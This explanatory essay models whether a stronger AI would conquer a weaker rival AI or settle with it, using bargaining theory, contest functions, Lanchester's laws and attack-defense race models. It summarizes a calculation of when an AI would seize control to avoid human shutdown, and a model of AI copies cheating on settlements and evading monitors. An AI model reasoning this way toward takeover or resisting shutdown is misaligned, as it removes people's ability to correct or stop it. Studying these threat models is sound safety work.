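# Whether a Stronger AI Would Conquer or Negotiate with a Weaker Rival AI

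## The question and the basic comparison of war with a split

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) increasingly build agents, programs that pursue a goal over many steps and choose their own actions. As more of these agents are used, they will have to deal with one another, and some of their goals will conflict. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) starts from this prospect and reports experiments on making such conflicts less dangerous. This section considers the case where two AIs want the same resources, such as computing power or energy, and one is more capable. The stronger AI could attack and try to take everything, or it could agree to leave the weaker one a share.

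Two AIs with unrelated goals can still want the same resources. An AI that proves theorems and an AI that designs drugs, for example, can both use the same chips. More power and resources help with almost any goal, which the AI safety literature calls instrumental convergence. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies this point to conflict between AI and people, but the same reasoning applies between two AIs. It doesn't require a view about the inner life of machines. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, treats a system's preferences as a summary of what it reliably does, and theories of bargaining need no more than that. Even as bystanders, people have a stake in whether AIs fight, since humanity could end up as a "civilian casualty", as *The Polarity Problem* warns.

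A war between two AIs is an attempt by one to disable or subdue the other without its agreement, by any means. Corrupting the rival's data or cutting off its electricity would count, as would a missile strike. This definition is broader than Goldstein's, which requires large-scale, sustained violence. It is narrower than that of "conflict" in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), which covers any case in which agents with different goals fail to cooperate. A settlement, or split, is an agreed division of resources or influence that gives some weight to both sides' goals. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* suggests what the two might bargain over, such as an allocation of computing power or the contents of the document that sets out how a jointly trained successor should behave.

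### What "stronger" can mean

The capability gap is the difference between two AIs in their power to get what they want against opposition. It depends on several factors, which may favor different AIs.

Skill is the most obvious kind of strength. Mohseni defines capability as the amount of its goal an AI achieves per unit of resources. He separates this from how much damage each side can do to the other and from bargaining power, which covers patience, speed of action and the ability to make commitments. In his model of trade between humans and an AI with no concern for them, the AI's capability does not affect whether a deal can leave both sides better off than they would be without each other, because higher capability multiplies what the AI gains from cooperating and what it could get alone by the same factor. This result concerns humans and an AI, and it should not be applied in full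 to two AIs, but it is a reason not to assume that the more skilled AI is stronger.

Resources can outweigh skill. If A gets twice as much useful work as B from each unit of computing power, but B has five times as many units, B gets two and a half times as much done as A. Computing power also limits how many copies of itself each AI can run. Hammond and colleagues point out that developers can easily duplicate software, so one expensive training run can supply millions of running instances. Even an AI that reasons brilliantly can be weak if its rival controls the power supply to its hardware.

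An AI that acts sooner may do damage before its opponent responds, but Goldstein, who imagines decisions at the scale of nanoseconds, thinks it is hard to predict how a difference in speed affects the odds of victory. A head start in development is a separate advantage. During the lag, the time by which one AI's development trails the other's, the leader can gather hardware, improve its software or entrench itself. The value of a given lag depends on what the leader manages to do with it.

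The smarter AI need not be the stronger one. Test scores don't settle which is stronger either, because, as Goldstein observes, there is no obvious way to convert the percentage of multiple-choice questions an AI answers correctly into its chance of winning a conflict. The basic model of war avoids this problem by using only one number, the probability that a given side would win. Skill, hardware, speed and head start all enter the model through that probability, but someone still has to estimate it.

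### The bargaining model of war

The model comes from political science, where the puzzle is why wars keep happening even though they do both sides great harm. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) argues that most of the standard explanations do not solve this puzzle. The absence of a world government means that nothing stops states from fighting, but it does not explain why they would choose such a destructive method. Showing that a state expects to gain from war is not enough either, because an explanation has to show why the two sides could not find an agreement that both would have preferred to fighting.

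Suppose two AIs, A and B, are competing for 100 units of computing power. If they fight, A has a 90 percent chance of winning, but the fighting destroys 20 units, so the winner gets only 80. War is therefore worth 72 units on average to A and 8 to B. A does better than war with any share above 72, and B does better with any share above 8, so both do better under any split that gives A between 72 and 92 units and B the rest.

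This set of splits is the bargaining range. A may prefer a war worth 72 units to getting nothing, but it would do better to accept an offer of 75 with no fighting.

The general formula takes two lines. Let the whole prize be 1, let *p* be A's chance of winning and let *d* be the cost of war, the fraction of the prize that fighting destroys. This is the form Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, uses. A's value for war is *p*(1 − *d*), and A will accept no less. B's value for war is (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*), so B will let A have at most what remains after B has received that amount, namely 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). A's share *x* must therefore satisfy

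*p*(1 − *d*) < *x* < 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*).

Goldstein mistakenly gives the range for A's share as *p*(1 − *d*) to (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). The second expression is what war is worth to B, so the upper limit on A's share is the whole prize minus that amount, 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*), which equals *p*(1 − *d*) + *d*. The range is therefore *d* wide whatever the value of *p*, because *d* is what war would destroy and what the two sides can share if they don't fight.

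Where they settle within the range depends on how they bargain. In Powell's version, B makes the only offer. It offers A 72, the least A would accept, and keeps 28. War would have left B with 8, so B gets the whole saving of 20. If A makes the only offer instead, it asks for just under 92 and gets almost all of the saving. Mohseni adapts a solution proposed by the economist John Nash, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains over their disagreement points, meaning what each expects to get if they reach no agreement. With war as the disagreement point and equal bargaining power, this gives A 82 and B 18. DiGiovanni does not assume that AIs would converge on Nash's solution or any other. In his model, they can lock in incompatible demands, with one insisting on half of the resource and the other on 70 percent. Each then falls back on its outside option, which may be to fight or to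 leave the resource alone.

In Fearon's own example, two players divide $100, and a war costs each of them $20 instead of destroying part of the prize. Each has an even chance of winning, so war is worth $30 to each, and both would do better with any division from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31. If A instead has a 90 percent chance of winning, war is worth $70 to A and minus $10 to B, so B would rather hand over the whole $100 than fight. That cannot happen when war only destroys part of the prize, because the worst B can do then is end up with nothing. The losses are also divided differently. Fearon's players lose $20 each, but of the 20 units destroyed in the example with computing power, 18 come out of A's expected share and only 2 out of B's, because A had a 90 percent chance of winning them. Which version fits two AIs better depends on whether their fighting would mainly damage what they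 are fighting over or the AIs themselves.

The range depends on three assumptions that Fearon spells out. Both sides must know that there is some true probability of victory, even if their estimates of it differ. Neither side can prefer a gamble to a guaranteed share equal to the gamble's average outcome. And the prize must be divisible, or the sides must be able to even up the deal with something else. Computing power and energy are easy to divide. Fearon thinks most disputes between states can be made divisible too, through payments or even by drawing lots, as Mafia families have done with construction contracts to avoid killing each other over them.

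The assumption about gambling seems less likely to hold for AIs. An AI might have a goal that is worth almost nothing unless it controls nearly everything, and such an AI would turn down 75 units for a good chance at 80. Powell argues that even then, both sides would prefer some agreements to war. They could draw lots for the undamaged prize, with A holding 90 percent of the tickets. Each would have the same chance of winning as in a war, but the winner would get 100 units instead of 80. The problem, according to Powell, is getting the loser to hand over its stake afterwards.

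### What a capability gap changes

The table keeps the cost of war at 20 units out of 100 and varies only A's chance of winning.

| A's chance of winning | Value of war to A | Value of war to B | Shares for A that both prefer to war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 | 40 | 40 to 60 |
| 70% | 56 | 24 | 56 to 76 |
| 90% | 72 | 8 | 72 to 92 |
| 99% | 79.2 | 0.8 | 79.2 to 99.2 |
| 100% | 80 | 0 | 80 to 100 |

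A larger capability gap moves the range up but does not narrow it. Even an AI certain of victory does better with 85 units and no war than with the 80 it would have left after winning. In this model, a gap in strength therefore changes how much each side gets but does not by itself cause war. Opposed goals do not cause war by themselves either, since each side already wants every unit for itself.

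A gap in strength can make an existing division untenable. Powell calls a side dissatisfied when it would rather fight than keep what it has. If A currently holds 60 of the 100 units, it is dissatisfied, because war is worth 72 to it, and B must give up some of its share to keep the peace. If A already holds 80, neither side gains by attacking, even though they are unequal. The warning sign is that one AI holds less than it could expect to win by force.

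Very large gaps in power raise a serious reservation. Goldstein sets aside systems dramatically stronger than humans because the losses from conflict shrink as the disparity in power grows, until bargaining theory applies as little as it does to people stepping on anthills. In the formula, *d* falls. Suppose A wins 99 times in 100 and war destroys only 1 unit. The range still exists, but it runs from about 98 to about 99 units for A, and B can hope for 2 at best. Such a settlement is hard to tell from surrender, and almost any friction would upset it.

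Much therefore depends on how much the AIs would lose in a war, measured by what they care about. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022), in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, point out that a conflict that is bad by human standards might not be bad by the standards of artificial general intelligences (AIs with broadly human abilities or better). Ruined cities would add nothing to *d* if neither AI had any use for them. And if the prize is everything that could be gathered over a very long future, the damage from one war on one planet may be a tiny fraction of it.

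A split has costs too. Each side may have to keep arming itself and watching the other, may lose the advantages of running everything as one operation, and bears some risk of a later attack. Powell shows that states may choose to fight when the long-run expense of deterring an attack exceeds the expected cost of trying to remove the threat. *The Causes of War*, a set of lecture notes by Slantchev (2005), lists the "costs of peace" among four reasons why fully rational sides might go to war. In the example, war leaves 80 of the 100 units, 72 for A and 8 for B, so a split cannot match war for both sides if maintaining it uses up more than 20 units over its lifetime. If it uses up 25, for instance, only 75 remain to divide.

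On this account, whether a stronger AI would fight depends on how likely each side is to win, what could stop the two from reaching a deal inside the range, and how many resources it would take to maintain a deal. Negotiations could fail because each AI may hide its strength (private information) or be unable to bind itself to keep its word (a commitment problem).

The evidence on these questions is uneven. It includes formal models and conceptual arguments, a long record of wars between human groups, laboratory experiments with people and with AI systems, and some observation of systems already in use. Hammond and colleagues described groups of advanced AI agents as still relatively rare in 2025, though some were already trading large sums and recommending actions to military commanders. There appears to be no public record of a war between two advanced AIs, so every answer requires some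 extrapolation from other kinds of conflict.

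## Models of which side would win

The bargaining model takes A's chance of winning as given. Economists calculate that chance from the two sides' strengths, using a formula called a contest function. Depending on the formula, an AI twice as strong as its rival might win two wars out of three or practically every war.

### Ratios and differences

The most common formula uses the ratio of the two strengths. If A and B also stand for how strong the two AIs are, A's chance of winning is

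*p* = A^*m* / (A^*m* + B^*m*).

The exponent *m* measures decisiveness, or how reliably the stronger side wins. Equally strong sides have an even chance of winning at any *m*. The table gives A's chance of winning at other ratios of strength.

| A's strength relative to B's | *m* = 1 | *m* = 2 | *m* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 52% | 55% | 59% |
| 2 times | 67% | 80% | 94% |
| 5 times | 83% | 96% | 99.8% |
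| 10 times | 91% | 99% | 99.99% |

A longer war raises *m*. *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (Park and Tegmark, 2023) models a struggle between people who want to restrict AI and people who want to replace workers with it, but its mathematics would work for any two sides. It treats the conflict as a chain of battles that ends when one side runs out of ground. Suppose A is twice as strong as B, wins each battle two thirds of the time, and the war ends once either side is three battles ahead. A then wins eight wars out of nine, exactly what the ratio formula gives for *m* = 3. A weaker AI would therefore have a better chance in one quick exchange than in a long campaign, if neither side's strength changes during the war.

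Park and Tegmark also allow for an advantage to the side defending its own territory. Their formula multiplies the defender's odds of winning by a fixed factor. If the factor is three, an attacker twice as strong as the defender has odds of 2 to 3 (a 40 percent chance of winning) instead of 2 to 1 (about 67 percent).

The main alternative uses the difference between the strengths instead of their ratio:

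*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*k*(A − B))),

where *k* sets how much each extra unit of strength matters. With *k* = 0.04, an AI with 100 units has an 88 percent chance against one with 50, and an AI with 1,000 units has the same 88 percent chance against one with 950. The ratio formula with *m* = 1 gives 67 percent in the first case and 51 percent in the second.

Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, expects the ratio form to fit fights on an open, uniform battlefield where both sides are fully informed and their weapons never lose effectiveness. He expects the difference form to fit better where the loser has places to hide, information is poor, and the winner gets tired or distracted. Under those conditions, even a side that doesn't fight keeps something, because the winner has to find and extract the spoils. A weak AI would have places to hide if it had copies of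 itself on machines its rival couldn't locate.

The choice of formula also affects whether the two sides arm at all. Under the ratio form, if neither side had any forces, either could win everything by building the smallest force, so at least one side would always arm. Under the difference form, Hirshleifer finds cases where neither does. With *k* = 0.04 and a prize worth 100 to each side, both can spend nothing and keep half. If the prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other, the first spends about 66 and the second spends nothing, keeping about 7 percent of the prize. In both cases, each side does best by spending what it does, given what the other spends, without any agreement between them.

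### Numbers against quality

Around the start of the First World War, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester used two simple models of attrition to try to describe how the fighting goes, which contest functions don't do.

In one model, every unit can aim at any enemy unit, so each side loses units at a rate proportional to the number of enemies still shooting. An extra unit then helps in two ways, because it adds fire and spreads the enemy's fire over one more target. This gives the square law, in which a side's fighting strength is the quality of its units multiplied by the square of their number. In the other model, the sides fire blindly into an area or fight one against one, and massing forces brings no special benefit. Strength is then quality multiplied by number, which is the linear law.

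Under either law, the side with the higher strength wins for certain if both fight to the end. Hirshleifer points out that this is the ratio formula as *m* goes to infinity. The laws can also be used to estimate the winner's losses. A winner that starts with A units against B equally effective units finishes with √(A² − B²) under the square law and A − B under the linear law.

| Size of the weaker side, against 100 equal units | Winner's survivors, square law | Winner's survivors, linear law |
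|---|---|---|
| 90 | 44 | 10 |
| 75 | 66 | 25 |
| 50 | 87 | 50 |
| 10 | 99.5 | 90 |

The stronger side loses less in winning as the capability gap grows, and under the square law its losses fall quickly. The table of bargaining ranges above left this out by holding the losses from war fixed at 20 percent. Suppose instead that the AIs would fight each other using chips that both of them want. Under the square law, a war of 100 chips against 90 destroys 77 percent of all the chips, 100 against 50 destroys 42 percent, and 100 against 10 destroys about 10 percent. The bargaining range is as wide as the share destroyed, so a larger capability gap narrows it here, unlike in the table.

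The two laws also differ on how far skill can make up for smaller numbers. To match its opponent, a side outnumbered three to one needs units three times as good under the linear law and nine times as good under the square law. For example, 200 machine guns, each with 25 times the firepower of a rifle, are an even match for 1,000 rifles that can concentrate their fire. Five rifles attack each machine gun, so it lasts a fifth as long as a rifle would and does only five times a rifle's damage.

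In the earlier example, where B's greater computing power outweighed A's skill, B is two and a half times as strong as A under the linear law and twelve and a half times as strong under the square law. A more skilled AI with less hardware would want to keep its rival's copies from all attacking at once, perhaps by making them come through a single guarded connection.

Hiding can matter even more. In a variant of the model for ambushes, the hidden side aims at individual targets while the exposed side fires into the general area. Ten hidden fighters, each a thousand times as effective as their opponents, beat a hundred and lose five. Under the ordinary square law, the ten would need to be only a hundred times as effective to match the hundred, so the thousandfold figure mostly reflects how hard it is to hit someone you can't see.

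Lanchester's laws are more useful for thinking about concentration of forces than for forecasting. *Lanchester's Square Law in Theory and Practice* (Johnson, 1990) reports that tests on historical battles have had mixed results, and that the square law has failed in most cases. The Dupuy Institute's *The Lanchester Equations and Historical Warfare* (2018) describes a test in which the analyst Willard fitted casualties to the initial sizes of the forces. Lanchester's laws allow an exponent between 0 and 1, but the fitted values ran from −0.27 to −0.87. A negative exponent means that the more a force outnumbered its enemy, the larger its share of the casualties tended to be. This pattern could occur even if numbers helped, because outnumbered forces may have fought mostly where they had good terrain or better troops.

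### A race between attack and defense

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein measure the leader's advantage in time. Their draft paper, *The Polarity Problem*, asks whether one superintelligent AI or several will shape the future. In their basic Lag-Attack-Defense model, the first AI able to attack knows it is first and attacks as soon as it can, while the second AI prepares a defense. An attack permanently disables a rival that has no defense in place, and a completed defense stops every attack.

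Both AIs take the same time to go from first existing to being able to act, so this period cancels out. The first AI wins if

attack time < lag + defense time.

Suppose the second AI starts 20 days after the first, and an attack takes 30 days to prepare. If a defense takes 5 days, it is ready on day 25 and the second AI survives. If a defense takes 15 days, it isn't ready until day 35, five days after the attack. Because of the head start, the second AI can lose even when defending is much quicker than attacking. The first AI is sure to win if either the lag or the defense time is longer than the attack time.

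Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give an example for someone who expects the lag to last months, an attack to take days and a defense about half as long as an attack. That person might assign these probabilities:

| Order of the three times, longest first | Probability | Does the first AI win? |
|---|---|---|
| Attack, lag, defense | 4% | Depends on the exact times |
| Attack, defense, lag | 4% | Depends on the exact times |
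| Lag, attack, defense | 70% | Yes |
| Lag, defense, attack | 20% | Yes |
| Defense, attack, lag | 1% | Yes |
| Defense, lag, attack | 1% | Yes |

The first AI's chance of winning is therefore at least 92 percent. A second method gives each time a normal distribution, which yields an exact probability:

| Lag (average ± standard deviation) | Attack time | Defense time | Chance that the first AI wins |
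|---|---|---|---|
| 60 ± 3 | 6 ± 1 | 3 ± 1 | about 100% |
| 15 ± 3 | 30 ± 3 | 3 ± 1 | about 0.3% |

These results are very sensitive to the inputs. Raising only the average lag in the second row, from 15 to 30, increases the first AI's chance from 0.3 percent to about 75 percent. Nobody knows any of these times for real AIs, so the model is more useful for showing which quantities matter than for forecasting.

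The basic model has the first AI attack automatically. In a later version it weighs the outcomes. If *P* is its estimated chance of success, it attacks when

*P* × (value of victory) + (1 − *P*) × (value of a failed attack) > value of not attacking.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that victory would be worth far more than leaving the rival alone, since a surviving rival could obstruct the leader, or even overtake and attack it. They expect a failed attack to be only somewhat worse than no attack, unless the rival can retaliate or cut off valuable trade. If victory is worth 100, not attacking 20 and a failed attack 10, the leader attacks when its chance of success is above 11 percent. If retaliation lowers the value of failure to −80, the leader needs a chance above 56 percent. If a failed attack is no worse than not attacking, any chance of success is enough.

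These numbers don't include a settlement. If a deal raised the value of not attacking from 20 to 80, and a failed attack were still worth 10, the leader would need a chance of success above 78 percent to justify attacking. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein exclude deals because they doubt the leader would keep one. It could take what the weaker AI conceded and then attack anyway. Their conclusion that leaders will almost always attack depends heavily on this commitment problem.

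Letting either AI attack changes little as long as both know which is ahead. The AI that is behind can win by attacking only if its lag plus its attack time is shorter than the leader's defense time, and the leader might disable it before it is ready.

Uncertainty about who is ahead makes a bigger difference. Suppose an attack takes 30 days to prepare, a defense takes 10, and one AI is 60 days behind the other. The leader's attack would succeed because it would be ready on day 30, before the other AI's defense on day 70. The other AI's attack would fail because it would not be ready until day 90, long after the leader's defense on day 10. An AI that thinks it is equally likely to be ahead or behind would therefore give its own attack only an even chance of success. It might also be attacked by a rival that is ahead of it, so defending becomes more attractive.

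Additional rivals also lower an attacker's chance of ending up alone. It has to beat every one of them while dividing its resources among the attacks, and it faces more potential attackers itself. If it has a 92 percent chance of beating each of five rivals and the outcomes are independent, its chance of beating all five is 66 percent.

### When more investment helps the defender

How much both sides invest can affect whether attack takes less time or fewer resources than defense. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) define the offense-defense balance as how effective spending on attack is relative to spending on defense in a particular kind of conflict, and ask how it changes when both sides spend more.

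One of Garfinkel and Dafoe's models concerns software flaws. An attacker can use any flaw that it has found and the defender has not. If a system has ten flaws and each side finds one at random, the attacker can expect 0.9 usable flaws, since the two sides will probably have found different ones. If each side finds five, the attacker can expect 2.5. If each finds nine, it can expect 0.9 again, and if each finds all ten, it has none. More investment by both sides therefore helps the attacker at first and then the defender, which Garfinkel and Dafoe call OD-scaling, for offensive-then-defensive.

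The two sides' efforts are equal throughout, so the ratio formula would give the attacker the same chance every time. Here, the attacker's chance depends on the amount of effort. Even an attacker that makes ten times the defender's effort gets nothing once the defender has found every flaw.

Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of an invasion works in a similar way. A small defending army has to spread thinly along the border, so the attacker can mass its troops at a few points and break through. With much larger armies on both sides, the defender can hold the whole border densely. Missile attacks probably don't follow this pattern, because too many interceptors defending a ship would get in each other's way. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore expect larger numbers of missiles to keep favoring the attacker. They are unsure about swarms of drones.

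The software model assumes that both sides are looking for the same ten flaws and that nobody adds new ones. But a much more capable AI might find kinds of flaw that its rival would miss however long it searched, so the rival's defenses would never be complete. If the two AIs worked in similar ways, they would tend to find the same flaws, which Garfinkel and Dafoe show would help the defender. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein lean towards thinking that defense takes longer than attack, partly because attackers have the advantage when both sides invest little. That reason is weaker if AIs make searching for flaws easy and thorough.

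An advantage for attackers also affects how much rivals must spend on arms to keep the peace. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states and finds that a moderate offensive advantage is the worst case, because the states have to arm heavily to deter each other and any war is large. With a strong offensive advantage, war is likely but tends to be short and less costly. With a strong defensive advantage, a small amount of arming is enough.

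### From a head start to a ratio of strength

Contest functions need strengths, while a head start comes in months. If both AIs' strength doubles at the same steady rate, the conversion is

ratio of strengths = 2^(lag / doubling time).

A six-month lead makes the leading AI about 1.4 times as strong as its rival if strength doubles every year, twice as strong if it doubles every six months, and four times as strong if it doubles every three months. With *m* = 2, the leader's chances of winning would be 67, 80 and 94 percent, respectively.

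Under steady doubling, a constant lag keeps the ratio constant, so waiting doesn't improve the leader's odds under the ratio formula. Waiting does improve them under the difference formula, because the gap between 200 and 100 is much larger than the gap between 2 and 1. If growth accelerates, perhaps because the AIs speed up their own development, the doubling time falls and the same lag produces a larger ratio.

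In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as a lead in technology and other resources large enough to take complete control of the world. This requires more than the ability to beat one rival, because the leader must be able to overcome everyone else together. In one of Bostrom's examples, an AI takes nine months to go from human level to the point where it drives most of its own improvement, and three more to become strongly superintelligent. A project with a six-month lead would then reach strong superintelligence three months before its nearest rival's AI began driving most of its own improvement.

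In the Lag-Attack-Defense model, this acceleration does not affect the outcome. The outcome depends only on the lag, the attack time and the defense time, and the lag is six months whether or not growth accelerates. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that this result depends on their assumption that these three times determine the outcome with certainty. If the chance of a successful attack depended on each side's strength at the time, acceleration would matter. That assumption seems more realistic, at least for a war that one surprise attack does not settle.

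Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that a decisive advantage can arise without a sudden leap. He assumed that AI would bring a change like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster, with progress spread across many projects. He suggested that, during the last 300 years, a country 30 years ahead of everyone else could have conquered the world. For instance, ironclad steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. At 10 to 100 times the speed, a lead of between about four months and three years might be enough. Kokotajlo thought one project could build such a lead by keeping its discoveries secret, and he put the chance that a single project or AI would gain a decisive advantage at 30 percent or more.

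He later withdrew a key step of the argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose a project has 90 ideas that nobody else has. If its rivals come up with 30 ideas a year, it is three years ahead. If they speed up to 300 a year, the same 90 ideas put it less than four months ahead. A leader that makes all its own discoveries can also speed up and keep its lead in time. But if most of a leader's progress comes from public research that its rivals can also use, its lead in time shrinks as everyone speeds up. In the formula above, the lag falls with the doubling time, so the ratio need not grow.

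Kokotajlo thinks a decisive advantage is possible even without a leap, particularly if research is concentrated. He guesses that a company doing 30 percent of the strategically important research at the start would probably have enough to gain one. A six-month lead of one AI over another is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much of the leader's progress the other can copy.

### What a single number leaves out

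Except for the Lag-Attack-Defense model, which uses three durations, and the attack and defense models, these formulas give each AI either one strength or one quality and one number of units. Under them, if A is stronger than B and B is stronger than C, then A must be stronger than C. But real fights could have results that no ranking by strength would predict. A might beat C by hacking into it, and C might beat B by cutting off its electricity, while B might beat A by running on isolated machines that A can't reach and using drones to destroy A's data center.

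A single number also can't show both how likely an AI is to win and how much it could make the winner lose. An AI with no hope of conquering its rival might still be able to wreck the hardware they are fighting over. A contest function would give it almost no chance of victory, yet its ability to do that damage could earn it a substantial share in a settlement. Lanchester's laws also leave this out, because they assume that both sides fight to the last unit and never retreat or sabotage anything.

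The basic Lag-Attack-Defense model assumes that both AIs prepare attacks and defenses equally fast, so one is stronger only because it started earlier. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein note that one could give each AI its own preparation times, though this would mean guessing more quantities. With separate times, an AI that started later but works faster could overcome its lag.

The values that determine the results are also guesses. Analysts can compare Lanchester's laws with records of past battles, but they have no similar records for estimating *m*, *k* or how long an AI's attack would take. If the stronger AI has a twofold advantage, raising *m* from 1 to 4 cuts the weaker AI's chance of winning from one in three to one in seventeen. An AI planning an attack would face the same uncertainty unless it could test its rival's defenses without starting a war.

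## Models of when the stronger side fights instead of settling

A settlement saves whatever a war would destroy, but maintaining the settlement can use up more resources than it saves. In that case, a stronger AI may have good reason to fight.

### The cost of war and the cost of a split

Suppose that both AIs know the odds and that neither likes or dislikes gambling. War would destroy a fraction *d* of the prize, and keeping a split would use up a fraction *c*. War leaves 1 − *d* for the two sides together, while a split leaves 1 − *c*. A split can make both better off than war only if

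*c* < *d*.

A's chance of winning does not appear in this condition, just as it does not affect the width of the bargaining range.

If two AIs dispute a prize of 100 units and the stronger one, A, must spend 2 units policing a split, 98 units remain to divide. If A is sure to win a war and its rival could destroy only 1 unit before losing, war would leave A with 99 units, so A does better by fighting, even compared with a split that gives its rival nothing. If the rival could destroy 5 units, war would leave A with 95, and the two could share the 3 extra units that a split would leave.

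A larger capability gap usually lowers *d*, as it does under Lanchester's square law. The resources needed to police the weaker rival may not fall as quickly, since a small rival with copies on scattered machines can be harder to watch than a large one in a single data center. In the extreme case of Goldstein's anthill, *d* is close to zero, so the stronger side does better by fighting if maintaining a split takes more than a tiny amount of resources. A split survives only if guarding the weak rival takes even fewer resources than beating it and hunting down its last hidden copies.

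### Arming in peacetime

Weapons may be the largest expense in maintaining a settlement. *Economics of Conflict* (Garfinkel and Skaperdas, 2007) surveys models in which no court or police force protects property, so each side's share depends on its weapons.

In the simplest model in *Economics of Conflict*, two equal sides contest a prize, and each decides how much to spend on arms. The ratio formula gives their chances of winning. With a prize of 100 and a decisiveness of *m* = 1, each side spends 25 and can expect 25 after subtracting that spending. Arms use up half the prize whether the two sides fight for all of it or peacefully divide it in proportion to their arms. At *m* = 0.5, each spends 12.5 and can expect 37.5. If both disarmed and shared the prize equally, each would have 50, but either could then take everything with a tiny force, so they would need an enforceable disarmament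 agreement.

A side with more resources does not necessarily end up better armed. In a second model, each side can turn its resources into arms or into useful output, and the winner takes everyone's output. Suppose A has 120 units, B has 80 and *m* = 1. Each side puts 50 units into arms, so they have equal chances of winning and spend half of their combined 200 units on arms. Hirshleifer called this the paradox of power. The poorer side has less to lose by cutting its own production and more to gain by seizing its rival's. The two sides arm equally as long as the poorer side has at least a third of the richer side's resources. Below that, the richer side's advantage grows slowly as the gap widens. With 160 units against 40, B spends everything on arms, A spends about 49, and A's chance of winning is only 55 percent.

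In the same model, the more productive side is less likely to win. If A gets four times as much useful output as B from each unit of resources, A gives up four times as much output for each unit it puts into arms, and its chance of winning falls to one in three. This probably would not hold for AIs, because the model makes A better at production but no better at making weapons. If A's skill helped equally with both, A would behave like a side with more resources, and the two would arm equally again. The model is more useful as a warning against estimating an AI's chance of winning from its total resources, because that chance depends on how much each side is willing to turn into weapons.

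The prospect of buying arms again every year can favor war, though spending on arms that both sides have already bought does not. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2000), in *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information*, argue that fully informed and rational sides may fight because a victory today brings an advantage that compounds over time.

For example, suppose two equal AIs compete over two periods for a prize of 100 in each, and each has already spent 25 on arms for the first period. If they settle, each gets 50 now. In the second period, each spends another 25 on arms and gets another 50, for a total of 75. If they fight now, the war destroys 20 of the first prize. The winner takes the remaining 80 and the whole 100 in the second period, with no rival left to arm against. Each AI has an even chance of winning this 180, which is worth 90, so both prefer war to the 75 from settling.

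Patience makes war more attractive. If the AIs did not care about the second period at all, settling would be worth 50 and fighting 40. War becomes the better choice once they value a unit in the second period at more than 0.4 units now. A long future raises the value of not having a rival in this model, although people often expect it to encourage cooperation because each side can later punish the other for breaking a deal. McBride and Skaperdas (2014), in *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*, report that a laboratory experiment agreed with the prediction that valuing the future more favors fighting.

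The example assumes that the winner faces no threats afterwards. If a third AI remained, the winner would have to keep arming, and the saving would shrink or disappear.

### The risk of a later attack

A split also leaves the rival able to attack later. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, calculates how much reward an AI would give up to end a similar danger, the chance that people will shut it down. The AI earns a reward *r* in each period until people shut it down, and the probability of shutdown is the same in every period. It can remove that danger permanently by seizing control, at a one-off cost *C*.

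Suppose the chance of shutdown is 1 percent per period, and the AI values a reward one period later at 99 percent of the same reward now. If it earns *r* per period, staying exposed to shutdown is worth about 50*r*, and seizing control at cost *C* is worth 99*r* − *C*. The AI therefore attacks if *C* is less than about 49*r*. If it values a reward one period later at only 90 percent, it doesn't attack even when *C* is zero, because it earns nothing during the period it spends attacking.

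The calculation works equally well if the danger comes from another AI, though Saklakov leaves conflicts among several AIs for later work. Two of its assumptions favor attacking. The first is that every attack succeeds. If a failed attack left the patient AI with nothing, it would need a better than 51 percent chance of success, even if a successful attack caused it no losses. The second is that the only alternative to attacking is leaving things as they are. A threatened rival could offer resources in exchange for peace or give up the weapons that worry the other side, so a deal might be better than attacking even when attacking is better than doing nothing.

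The danger to a settlement can come partly from inside the stronger AI. Mohseni models a population of AI variants that grow in proportion to the resources they keep. Some variants leave a share for humans, and others keep everything. Those that keep everything spread unless their expected penalty is at least as large as the share the others give away.

This result can also apply when the weaker side is an AI. If a settlement promises B 20 percent, and A's monitors catch half of the copies that break it and confiscate 30 percent of their resources, the expected penalty is 15 percent. That is less than the 20 percent promised to B, so the cheating copies outgrow the honest ones. If A uses its own copies as monitors, some of the monitors may also become cheaters. With an expected penalty that starts at 40 percent, cheating then dies out if fewer than half of the copies cheat and takes over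 if more than half do. An AI could avoid this problem by centrally controlling its copies' growth, but having to do so would make the split less attractive.

### Preferences about gambling

War is a gamble, so an AI's choice between war and a settlement also depends on how much it values each additional unit of resources. The table uses the earlier example, in which A has a 90 percent chance of winning and war destroys 20 of the 100 units. For simplicity, it assumes that both AIs value resources in the same way.

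| Value of a share of *x* units | Least A would accept | Least B would accept | Left over to bargain about |
|---|---|---|---|
| √*x* | 65 | 1 | 34 |
| *x* | 72 | 8 | 20 |
| *x*² | 76 | 25 | none (1 unit short) |

With square-root values, each extra unit matters less than the one before. War gives A a 90 percent chance of 80 units, which has a value of 0.9 × √80, or about 8.05. A guaranteed 65 units has about the same value, so A would accept 7 fewer units than in the middle row to avoid the gamble. An AI might value resources this way if its main task needed only a modest amount of computing power and the rest served as a reserve.

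If each side's value is the square of the units it gets, each extra unit matters more than the one before, as it might for an AI whose project only works on a very large scale. A now needs 76 units and B needs 25, which together exceed the whole prize, so no fixed split satisfies both. If only one of them valued resources this way and the other valued them in proportion to the amount, some split would still satisfy both.

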